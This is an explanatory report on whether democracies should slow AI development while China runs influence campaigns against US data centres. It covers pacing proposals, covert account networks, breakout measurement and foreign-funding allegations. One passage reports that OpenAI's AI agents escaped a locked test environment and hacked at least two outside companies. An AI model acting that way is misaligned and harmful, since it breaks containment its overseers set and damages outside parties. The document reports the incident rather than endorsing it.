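# Should democracies restrain AI development while rivals use hostile influence tactics against them?

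## What is the dispute about?

Restraint in AI development means that a democracy chooses to limit, by law or voluntary commitment, how fast, how far or under what conditions companies develop AI. The opposite policy, unilateral competition, is to develop AI as fast as possible without waiting for rivals to accept limits. The debate between the two changed in the United States in 2026, when a cabinet member and several investors and advocacy groups began to claim that China was stirring up Americans against AI, especially against the data centres it runs on.

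Hostile influence tactics are covert or deceptive ways a foreign state or its proxies try to shape another country's decisions. If a rival uses them to slow a democracy's AI development, the democracy could drop its restraints on AI, keep them, or change their form. Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China in 2025 and 2026, and only occasionally covers other democracies.

### What restraint covers

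Safety testing is one of the milder restraints. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for binding audits of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. China already requires models to pass government safety and content reviews before release, though the rules do not cover later changes, according to Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).

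Delay is a stricter restraint. A company can hold back a finished model, or a government can make the company wait until the model passes a test. Companies have also stopped work of their own accord. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios reported both statements in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

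Pacing is restraint that deliberately slows the growth of frontier AI capabilities without stopping it. The term spread with "Pacing the Frontier", a 28 July 2026 statement by employees of the leading AI companies. The signatories wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (text reproduced by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, as quoted by Willison (2026), who counted 1,324 names. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described this as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the companies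 to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework at once.

In American AI politics, a moratorium usually means a legal pause on approving or building data centres. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a federal moratorium that would last until national safeguards on safety, jobs and electricity prices were in place. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Senator Bernie Sanders's office, 2026) presents the moratorium as a way to slow AI development and give democracy time to catch up.

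Data centres house the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Anthropic, in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. A country that stops adding data centres will eventually stop adding computing power, and its companies will then train new models more slowly than they otherwise would. People who oppose a particular project may not be trying to slow AI, and many worry about power bills or water. If enough counties refuse permits for those reasons, they still contribute to a slowdown, but a single refusal may change nothing because the developer can build elsewhere. *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that some analysts expected developers to do so after the November elections. A national moratorium would close off the other states,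 and the Sanders bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards, which would make it harder to move construction abroad.

Few of the people involved hold either extreme position. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. Amodei has said he favours trying to slow down on a similar condition. Senator Bernie Sanders's office cites both. Amodei also signed the July statement, while his company argues that democracies must lead in AI. Unilateral competition is also different from holding China back. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, describes how American policy since 2022 has combined a push for leadership at home with export controls intended to slow China. A government could in principle keep the export controls while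 limiting how fast its own companies develop AI.

### The three tactics

An information operation is an organised effort to shape opinion abroad, often through accounts that hide who runs them. Investigators call a social media account inauthentic when it misrepresents who is behind it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an earlier case from another industry. In 2022 a Chinese network used inauthentic accounts to disparage the Australian company Lynas Rare Earths over a processing plant it planned in Texas, then targeted Canadian and American mining firms. Attribution is the judgement of who ran an operation and on whose orders. Breakout is the spread of its content beyond its own accounts to real audiences, other platforms or the press. The two must be assessed separately, because an investigator can attribute an operation correctly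 and find no breakout.

Open propaganda differs from covert propaganda because readers can see where it comes from, as when China Daily publishes an article against American data centres under its own name. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, complains that analysts lump the two together. He reviewed the examples collected by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, and found that nearly all of them were foreign outlets and accounts translating or reposting the work of American journalists and researchers. Alethea did not dispute this, but replied that foreign actors often don't need to invent anything. Both points can be true, since accurate material can serve a hostile purpose, but a government that wants to stop such material has to identify deception in something other than its content.

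The second tactic is to exploit open legal and civic procedures. In a democracy almost anyone can object to a permit, sue a developer, fund a campaign group, collect signatures or speak at a council meeting, and a foreign state could work through people who do these things. Every step may be lawful. Hidden foreign money or direction would make it hostile, but outsiders find that hard to establish. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, alleges that a network with ties to China has helped to block data centres in this way. Yet Sam Lyman, who wrote its study, concedes in the institute's *China-Aligned 'Ground Game' Stalled or Blocked $23.6 Billion in American AI Infrastructure* (2026) that most of the mobilising is "on its surface, normal civic life".

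Writers on this subject often use the term legal warfare, which means using law, courts or legal procedure to weaken an opponent. It is one of the "three warfares" of the People's Liberation Army, the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party. The other two are public opinion warfare, which is aimed at audiences at home and abroad, and psychological warfare, which is aimed at foreign decision-makers. China introduced all three in 2003, when it revised the army's political work guidelines (Mattis 2018, *China's 'Three Warfares' in Perspective*). They apply in peacetime as well as in war, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA's Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares*. The Heritage Foundation's *Winning Without Fighting* describes legal warfare as an offensive weapon for hamstringing opponents, while Mattis stresses its use to justify China's own conduct, as when Chinese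 officials present the interception of foreign ships in the South China Sea as domestic law enforcement. Mattis also warns against using the three warfares as a name for all Chinese influence work, because the army is only one of many Party and state bodies that do it.

The remaining tactic is extracting knowledge from open research and open access to models. Its purpose is to acquire something rather than to change minds, so it fits the word "influence" least well, but it belongs here because it affects whether restraint can work at all. A follower can read published papers, download open-weight models (whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and modify them), and practise distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions. Drafting is the wider term for all the ways a follower gains from being close behind a leader,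 including cheaper second-hand data. Much of this is neither covert nor hostile, and it runs in more than one direction, since Chinese companies publish open-weight models that Americans can use. Distillation through disguised accounts, however, is covert. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on the practice at industrial scale while denying that it ever sought a ban on open-weight models.

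### Four inferences that people run together

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had caught Chinese operators posting about data centres. OpenAI had seen no sign that the campaign worked on any scale, but Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, still expected the news to feed Republican claims of foreign meddling. People draw at least four conclusions from news of this kind. These conclusions rest on different facts, and evidence for one often does not support another.

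#### A rival wants restraint, so restraint is bad

Lyman argues that China and its surrogates want to stop the American AI build-out so that Beijing can gain an advantage. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, likewise argues in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) that some nations will use deception to stop their rivals from building AI infrastructure. Even if this is true, it counts against restraint only if China's leaders want American restraint in particular rather than just division among Americans, have judged their own interest correctly, and would gain at America's expense. If both countries would suffer from AI that nobody can control, a rival may want a limit that is good for everyone.

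The kind of restraint also matters, because the Chinese government could welcome a halt that binds only the United States but resist a slowdown that binds both countries. Hajdari found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow its own companies, so a preference for the one-sided halt would be little evidence that it wants a joint slowdown.

#### The opposition is manufactured, so politicians can discount it

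The US Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, said on television that foreign propaganda was flooding the places where companies plan data centres. He offered no concrete evidence, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting, *В администрации Трампа объявили протесты против ИИ-дата-центров китайской пропагандой, не приведя доказательств*. Richards explains the appeal of such claims: "once tied to foreign influence, dissent becomes easier to dismiss."

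Dismissing opposition to data centres as foreign-made is fair only if foreign content reached real people and changed so many minds that the opposition would be small without it. Many people are suspicious because opinion changed so quickly. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which registered voters split evenly in August 2025 on having a data centre near them, but opposed it by 71% to 21% by May 2026. Foreign accounts would have needed a very wide reach to cause a swing that large, and nobody has shown that they had it. Alethea told Richards that its analysis does not try to measure impact. In *China has a growing role in US tech discourse*, Semafor reports that experts it spoke to called the idea of a foreign-seeded movement far-fetched and thought it likelier that Chinese media were exploiting existing divisions.

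Even if hostile influence were proven, the objections to data centres would still need answers. Whether data centres raise household electricity bills does not depend on who repeats the claim. The Insider reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the conservative American Enterprise Institute considers Chinese propaganda against data centres a real problem, but thinks that telling opponents the Chinese Communist Party paid for their views is a losing message.

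#### Openness leaks, so slowing down only hands over the lead

The lead here is the time it takes one country to match the capability of another's best models. The premise is partly sound, since followers do learn from leaders. The conclusion depends on what the follower can do once the leader slows. In a hypothetical case, a country leads by nine months and then stops for a year. A follower that does its own research at the leader's old speed catches up after nine months and is three months ahead by the end of the year. A follower that can only copy also catches up after nine months, but then has nothing left to copy and stops there. Real followers fall between the two. So the more China depends on leaks, the less able it is to overtake a leader that pauses, though it can still catch up.

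The conclusion also assumes that the leaks cannot be stopped, or that the computing power behind the lead cannot be protected. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that advanced chips and the tools to make them are the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. He also reported that Anthropic had barred companies from using its models if they were majority-owned by entities based in restricted regions such as China. If measures like these work, a democracy could protect its knowledge and its chips and still slow AI development.

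#### Interference shows a need for more regulation

Supporters of AI rules can use the same events to argue for tighter control of models, since the operators whom OpenAI caught had used an American model to write posts against American AI. But "regulation" covers rules with quite different targets. A limit on training frontier models would do nothing about fake accounts, which don't need a frontier model. A rule on who may use American models would be hard to enforce against operators who already hide their location and can switch to Chinese open-weight models running on their own machines. Disclosure rules for political money might reach hidden funding, but they have no bearing on how fast anyone should build AI. Anyone who argues that interference justifies regulation therefore has to name the rule, show that it would have hindered the conduct in question, and show that the benefit outweighs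 the harm to lawful speech and organising.

### From the first claims to the midterm elections

The main events of 2026 ran as follows.

- May: After residents of Box Elder County, Utah, protested against the approval of a 40,000-acre data centre project, its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, called the organisers proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, as Richards recounts.
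- 18 May: The Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) published a report alleging three channels of foreign influence on the campaign against data centres.
- Late May: Burgum made his claim about foreign propaganda.
- 10 June: OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of accounts, likely from China, that had used ChatGPT for covert influence work.
- 24 June: Ocasio-Cortez introduced the moratorium bill in the House, as announced in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the representative's office.
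- 30 June: The Bitcoin Policy Institute released its second report, on local campaigns against data centres.
- July: The New York Times reported, largely on the strength of Alethea's analysis, that China, Russia and others were trying to inflame the debate.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment.
- 28 July: Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier".
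- 4 September: State lawmakers asked the companies for a mutually agreed pacing framework.
- 15 September: Lyman testified about the alleged foreign campaign before a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026).
- 3 November: Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, as recorded by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Voters in dozens of localities backed limits on data centres, and Texas elected a governor who had called for a moratorium, as Ruddock (2026) reported in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

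## What did covert campaigns against American AI do, and did they work?

The accounts in the best-documented covert campaign against American data centres posted for a few days in January 2026 and, as far as outside researchers can tell, reached almost nobody. OpenAI described the campaign in June. In August, Elon Musk's social network X reported what looks like the same campaign, and some politicians soon spoke as if all 200,000 accounts in a network had campaigned against data centres.

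### The accounts OpenAI banned

OpenAI could read the operators' own instructions, which most investigators of propaganda never see. The people behind both clusters of accounts it banned wrote in Simplified Chinese, the standard script of mainland China, and used VPNs to hide their location because OpenAI does not offer its models in China.

OpenAI named one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial-level governments. They asked for short comments and cartoons in English that blamed data centres and AI for higher power bills. One request was for comic strips on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to promise to be available. The operators took the facts from a legitimate regional newspaper and wanted the comments to link data centres to the rising auction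 price, and that price to household bills. Accounts that were probably inauthentic then posted the results on X with links to genuine news stories. Their hashtags included #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess, although the campaign opposed data centres.

The operators whose work covered American electricity also asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write personal attacks on him. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about the country's failings. They also used ChatGPT to write code for automating logins and to polish their work reports. One report outlined a Facebook plan that used believable everyday personas, backup accounts, and paid advertising alongside ordinary posts.

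OpenAI could not establish who employed the operators of the other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs". Their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, and one user called his accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. They asked for remarks and cartoons attacking American tariffs and America's pursuit of technological dominance, and specified that the cartoons show Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. Some of the output was in Italian, Japanese or the traditional characters that Taiwanese readers use. The operators' subjects included rare earths, 5G and energy as well as AI, so this cluster is weak evidence of an effort to slow American AI in particular.

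OpenAI also tied "Tech and Tariffs" to a group of X accounts that had been claiming since late 2025 that hackers had exposed their ChatGPT data. OpenAI calls the claims entirely false. None of these accounts appeared to post text from its models, so OpenAI based the link on their behavior. They reposted material from "Tech and Tariffs", and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

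Some readers of the report claimed more than OpenAI did. FDD, for example, wrote that the operators were working "on behalf of Beijing". OpenAI did not produce an instruction from the central government, and in the case of "Tech and Tariffs" it could not name any institution. A contractor with provincial clients may well still follow priorities set in the capital, and OpenAI considers the data-centre activity consistent with that.

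### How far the posts spread

OpenAI gave "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest rating, Category One, on a measure called the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, now the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, devised the scale and published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six levels, which depend on how far an operation's content has travelled:

- Category One: the content stays within one community on one platform.
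- Category Two: the content reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its original community on any of them.
- Category Three: the content reaches several communities on several platforms, but the mainstream press does not pick it up.
- Category Four: mainstream news outlets repeat the content.
- Category Five: celebrities or other very prominent people amplify it.
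- Category Six: the operation provokes a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) explains the rating. Investigators had seen the activity on only one platform, and most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement. They found no authentic account with a large following that had shared the story about stolen ChatGPT data.

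OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) contains no rating, although news coverage often applies one cluster's rating to both. It mentions content on "multiple social media platforms", but every post it documents was on X. Under Nimmo's definitions, a presence on several platforms would make the campaign Category Two even if no outsider read the posts. This makes little practical difference, because OpenAI found no meaningful breakout for the data-centre posts either.

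The scale measures how widely a message spreads, not whether it persuades people. A film star could repeat a slogan to millions of people who ignore it. The scale can also underrate a message that reaches few people, which matters more for data centres because county boards and town councils decide many of the projects. A message that reached forty residents of one county could tip a vote there, and an investigator looking for wide circulation might miss it. The posts that OpenAI documented, however, were about prices on a regional grid rather than any particular site.

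### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm*, the accounts had names such as Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson and shared real articles from outlets such as The Southern Maryland Chronicle, adding commentary and sometimes AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

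X did not call any of the claims false. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* points out that X also named no operators, gave no figures for reach and did not explain what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, looked for the posts using a Clemson tool that keeps data from accounts X has suspended. He searched for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag he had noticed in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider, whose interview TNW summarises.

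Linvill's conclusion is probably right, but it goes slightly further than his data support. People can see a post without liking or sharing it, so a lack of engagement does not prove that nobody saw the posts. He also traced fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, all through a single hashtag. The others may have used different hashtags and reached more people. X could settle the question by publishing the view counts, but it had not done so when TNW wrote.

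In its August announcement, X supplied a number of accounts, but it did not independently discover a Chinese campaign against data centres separate from the one in the June report. Linvill called the two operations "very, very clearly connected", and Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* noted that the illustrations in X's examples were the same ones OpenAI had published.

Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who founded a nonprofit promoting AI safeguards, gave Deseret News (2026) a much larger number: "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000." Nothing X published supports this. X's announcement had drawn 3.2 million views by the time TNW reported on it. The announcement included examples of the posts, so the operators' cartoons found a large audience only after X exposed them as fakes.

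### What Alethea and Graphika found

Covert posts on X are a small part of what foreign outlets and accounts publish about data centres. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) counts roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media from January to June 2026, or about four a day. Around 46 Chinese state media articles contrasted successful Chinese computing infrastructure with American failure. This state media coverage is open propaganda, so readers can discount it.

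Alethea's examples of covert work are weaker. The most elaborate come from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that forges news sites. It published two stories attacking a data centre in Hrazdan, Armenia. One, on a fake TechCrunch site, alleged a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days, and the other appeared on a fake Gizmodo site under a real journalist's name. These stories show that a state-linked operation will fabricate stories against a specific facility, which the Chinese operators had no need to do, but not that anyone has done this to an American facility. Alethea's other covert example, the Telegram channel Rybar, openly supports the Kremlin.

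Alethea also describes Facebook groups with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" that people in Bangladesh run anonymously and that share AI-generated pictures attacking data centres. TikTok accounts publish near-identical videos in a format Alethea associates with content farms, which produce cheap material in bulk. Alethea does not identify a government behind the groups or the accounts. The operators more likely want advertising money, in which case they post about data centres because Americans are already angry about them. The only clearly Chinese item in this part of the analysis is a comic strip made with ChatGPT, from the campaign OpenAI had already exposed.

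Alethea does not report how many people saw the 700 mentions or the Facebook groups. It uses "coordinated" to mean content that, in its own assessment, did not spread naturally. It also stresses that the American opposition is real and that foreign states did not create it.

Graphika, an American company that maps online networks, looked for Chinese activity before the midterm elections. Its update of 30 October 2026, *The #Americans*, describes three sets of X accounts linked to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network. Some posed as American voters and posted on both sides of partisan disputes. One clue to their origin was full-width punctuation, which appears when someone types English on a Chinese-language keyboard. Most of the engagement came from other accounts in the same networks. The accounts posted about American politics in general rather than AI, but their operators had the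 same difficulty finding real readers. Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026) also credits Graphika with tracing 119 Spamouflage accounts that posted about AI and data centres on ten platforms. That would be wider than anything OpenAI documented, but the claim is second-hand and comes with no figures for reach.

### From effort to effect

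Renée DiResta analysed foreign influence networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory from 2019 to 2024. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she stresses that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Accounts can publish thousands of posts that nobody reads. People who do read them may be unmoved, or may already agree. Even those who change their minds may have no influence on any decision.

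Her example comes from the 2022 American midterms. Twitter (now X) found six inauthentic networks that had targeted the elections, three connected to China and three to Iran, and gave the data to outside researchers. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements, and one of the Iranian networks attracted some attention.

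These figures are a useful base rate. If nothing else is known about a covert Chinese campaign, most of its posts probably went unnoticed, though a handful of posts can attract most of an operation's audience. The sample includes only networks that Twitter caught. A more careful operation might both escape detection and attract more readers, and nobody can estimate from the caught networks how many such operations exist. Likes also do not always come from real readers, because accounts in a network often like one another's posts.

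To show that the data-centre campaign had an effect, researchers would need separate evidence of exposure, persuasion and influence on decisions. To measure exposure, they would need the platform's count of how many real Americans saw the posts, excluding the network's own accounts. To measure persuasion, they would need to survey the same people before and after the campaign, and compare those who saw the posts with similar people who did not. They could also show the cartoons to a randomly chosen half of a group and measure any difference in opinion. To find an influence on decisions, they would look for the operation's images or phrases in petitions, council testimony and campaign material.

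That last search would be unusually hard here. Investigators can trace a forged story about an earthquake from place to place because nobody else would have invented it. The Chinese operators mostly repeated a complaint that Americans were already making and linked to American newspapers. A resident who complains to a council about capacity prices could have got the point from a newspaper, a neighbour or a fake account, and her words would be the same in each case.

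The timing and scale of the posts still allow a rough test of their effect. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* cites a University of Pennsylvania survey that found opposition to local data centres 12 points higher in early August than in February and March. The posts that Linvill traced appeared in January, before the earlier survey, so most of the increase came after X had suspended the accounts. Twelve points is about 30 million adults. If each of the 90 posts had reached 10,000 Americans and converted one reader in ten, which is a very generous assumption, they would have converted 90,000 people, or 0.3% of the increase.

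The only evidence on whether the campaigns changed political decisions is what politicians say about their own motives. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data-centre construction in the state in August. According to TNW, he said that China was trying to influence the debate but that he had acted after listening to constituents. His word alone is weak evidence, because a politician would be unlikely to admit that foreign propaganda had swayed him, but his account is consistent with the timing and the engagement figures.

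### What OpenAI and X stand to gain

OpenAI and X both have a commercial interest in these findings. OpenAI and Musk's AI business depend on data centres, which OpenAI's report calls a foundation of American technological leadership. Companies will find it easier to win permits if voters come to see the opposition as a Chinese project. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in construction, and he advised treating such research with scepticism.

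How far to trust each company's account depends on what it disclosed. OpenAI published the operators' methods and admitted that its own product had written the material. It also reported that the campaign had failed, which gives little support to anyone who wants to blame China for opposition to data centers. "The debate existed already," Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. Outsiders cannot inspect the prompts, so they must take OpenAI's attribution largely on trust. X's announcement left out the campaign's reach, which would have made the campaign look less significant, and the company did not answer questions from Axios.

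Other participants also have interests. Alethea sells monitoring services, and it advises organisations with contested projects to assume that someone is already targeting the local discussion about them. DiResta is defending a field of research that lost much of its support in Washington. These interests don't cast doubt on the basic finding, because Linvill, who doesn't build data centres, found the fake accounts in his own records.

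### Why a failed operation may still matter

OpenAI argues that the campaigns matter because they show what the operators intend and which messages they are testing. It cites as a precedent Spamouflage's 2022 campaign against Lynas and other rare-earth companies. That campaign later targeted Appia Rare Earths & Uranium and USA Rare Earth, after announcements of new production capacity in North America. The American security firm Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute both concluded that the aim was to damage companies that challenged China's dominance of the market.

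OpenAI sees the same sequence in the attacks on itself as in an earlier campaign against rare-earth companies. China's 2021 five-year plan named high-end rare-earth materials as a priority, and fake accounts attacked the companies the following year. In October 2025 the Party's leadership adopted recommendations that raised the priority of AI in the next plan, and the false stories about ChatGPT followed. The parallel is suggestive but loose, because Chinese five-year plans name so many priorities that a campaign against almost any advanced industry could be matched to one. China was also defending a dominant position in rare earths, whereas the United States leads in AI. The operation against Lynas concerned a planned industrial plant, so it resembles the data-centre posts at least as closely as it resembles the attacks on OpenAI. OpenAI offers no evidence that the 2022 campaign delayed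 a plant.

The precedent makes it more plausible that some Chinese operators want to obstruct industries that compete with China's. It is less clear how much the Chinese state cares about data centres. One account in a thousand is a small share of X's bot farm, and the contractor's staff divided their time between power prices and harassing dissidents. A contractor that reports its work to a client also has a reason to produce posts even if nobody reads them. In June, Linvill told NPR that his team had not found much Chinese activity on the subject, and that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres (Michigan Public, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026).

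The argument that such operations may improve has better support. Graphika first reported on Spamouflage in 2019, as a spam network that targeted the Hong Kong protests. Graphika's *Reports & White Papers* list describes its February 2021 study, "Spamouflage Breakout", as covering a network that had finally started "to gain some traction". The list also includes a report on a cluster of accounts with computer-generated faces that attacked Belgium over its restrictions on 5G equipment, so the United States is not the only democracy to have faced fake accounts in a dispute over technology policy.

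In 2026, Graphika found further signs that operators were adapting. They appeared to have bought or hijacked an account about Philippine culture with more than 200,000 followers. Another account, with 13,700 followers, regularly drew responses from real users. An operation that put the capacity-auction cartoons on accounts like these could do much better than the one in January. The Facebook plan that OpenAI found, which included paid advertising and patiently built personas, also suggests that later operations could be more effective.

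The January campaign may also have failed partly because X stopped it early. Linvill thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they could attract followers. If so, their lack of engagement is little evidence of how the cartoons would have done with more time. DiResta says failed operations are still worth disrupting, because networks left alone can build credibility. X has not always acted so quickly. By early 2024 it had largely withdrawn from platforms' arrangements for sharing information about such networks, and DiResta reports that Stanford researchers found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them, including 81 linked to China.

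## Have foreign money and open legal procedures been used to shape AI policy?

Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to left-wing groups in the United States, some of which oppose data centres. A small socialist party with reported ties to these groups has helped to delay or stop several projects. The party's critics have not identified any payment or instruction for that work from Singham or the Chinese government, and most of the places that restricted data centres did so without the party's involvement.

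### How the open channels work

A developer who wants to build a data centre usually needs a local government to rezone the land or annex it to a city. Officials hold a public hearing before they vote, and anyone may speak. *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, a web page by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, reports that 58 people spoke at a Denver hearing in May 2026. Opponents can also win without a vote. Fortune (2026) reported that Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 190-acre data centre campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests, petitions and a change in the zoning rules.

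A formal petition under state or local law can force a referendum, while an online petition only shows officials how many people object. In Frederick County, Maryland, residents collected more than 21,000 signatures to put the county's map of data-centre land to a vote. The Sierra Club's *How One Maryland Community Is Fighting Data Centers and Defending Democracy* reports that several developers and landowners then sued to stop the referendum. In Monterey Park, California, about 86% of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres in June 2026.

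Foreign money could pay for organisers, signs, advertisements or lawyers at any of these stages, most likely through a nonprofit. Under American tax law, charities (501(c)(3) organisations) may do only limited lobbying, while advocacy groups (501(c)(4) organisations) may lobby without limit. Both may accept donations from abroad, and both file annual returns. The public version shows what they spent and which organisations they funded, but normally omits donors' names. Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving to candidates. The Federal Election Commission has interpreted that ban as not covering ballot measures, although some states ban foreign contributions to ballot measure campaigns. Federal lobbying rules do not cover people who speak at county hearings.

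The AI industry also uses 501(c)(4) groups. One of them, Build American AI, which is tied to a political fund that supports AI companies, had about $50 million in cash when it began a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) applies to a narrower set of cases. A person or group must register with the Justice Department if it does political or publicity work in the United States at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under that principal's direction or control. A foreign principal can be a government, a party, a company or an individual, including an American citizen who has made their home abroad, so Singham might count as one. The Act exempts some academic and commercial work, among other things. A group that takes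 foreign money but makes its own decisions does not have to register, and neither does a group that only agrees with Beijing. Investigators therefore need evidence of instructions as well as bank records to prove a violation.

### Three claimed channels

Most claims of foreign funding rest on two reports by Sam Lyman, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's head of research. The first, the institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), alleges that foreign influence reaches the debate through state media, Singham's network and foreign billionaires.

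Its evidence on state media is accurate but weak. The earliest Chinese item it cites about American data centres is an October 2025 video in which CGTN, China's state broadcaster, blamed the centres for rising energy prices. Popular Information, an American newsletter, found that the video had about 1,200 views. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* also points out that American outlets have published countless stories on the topics the Chinese outlets covered.

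The timing also fits the theory poorly. Before that video appeared, Tucson had rejected its project, Google had withdrawn from Franklin Township in Indiana, and Prince George's County in Maryland had paused its permits.

The report also counts a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in the Capitol in April 2026. Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, were Chinese. Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue is a professor who advises China's State Council. Both spoke in public under their own names. Lyman calls the panel the culmination of an influence campaign, but it cannot have prompted Sanders's moratorium bill, which he had introduced a month earlier.

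The claim about billionaires relies on large totals that have little to do with AI. Lyman writes that charities tied to foreign donors, including the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker, have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy. He also cites an American Energy Institute figure of $39 million from foreign donors to 12 groups that oppose data centres. Such groups have other campaigns, so the money may not have paid for work on data centres.

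Lyman's most direct chain begins with a 2024 grant of $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That group was one of more than 230 organisations that signed a letter in December 2025 demanding a national moratorium, and Sanders introduced his bill 107 days later. Lyman takes the short interval as a sign of coordination. He may well be right, but advocacy groups routinely coordinate with sympathetic legislators, and the interval doesn't show what the grant was for. Popular Information reports that the Wyss Foundation has said it did not make grants to oppose data centres. The donors in this channel are mainly Swiss, British and Danish, so the money would be foreign but not Chinese.

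### Singham and the party

The case against Singham is stronger because a 2023 New York Times investigation traced his money through tax filings and found that groups he funds closely follow Chinese government positions. They also shared staff and office space. Lyman cites a Fox News review of tax filings that put Singham's payments to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023 at about $278 million. One recipient was the anti-war group CodePink, whose co-founder Jodie Evans is married to Singham. CodePink published an article against data centres in January 2026.

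The record of payments stops before the data-centre fights began. Singham sent much of the money through a charitable fund at Goldman Sachs. A spokesperson for the bank said the fund had paid out nothing since August 2023 and closed in early 2024, according to Outlook India's *US Grand Jury Investigates China-Linked Tech Tycoon Neville Roy Singham*. The recipients may have saved some of the money, and Singham may have found other ways to send more.

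Lyman's second report is about the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a Marxist-Leninist party that won 167,772 votes in the 2024 presidential election. The PSL is not one of the six nonprofits, but the Washington Free Beacon found that it shares funding and personnel ties with groups in Singham's network, according to RedState, a conservative site. A House Oversight Committee letter quoted in Townhall's *DOJ Launches Investigation Into CCP-Aligned Millionaire* (2026) called Singham "the main backer behind" the party. The party does not disclose its donors, and an article on Garry's List that presents the institute's research acknowledges that the public cannot tell whether China or any other foreign actor funds the party's campaigns.

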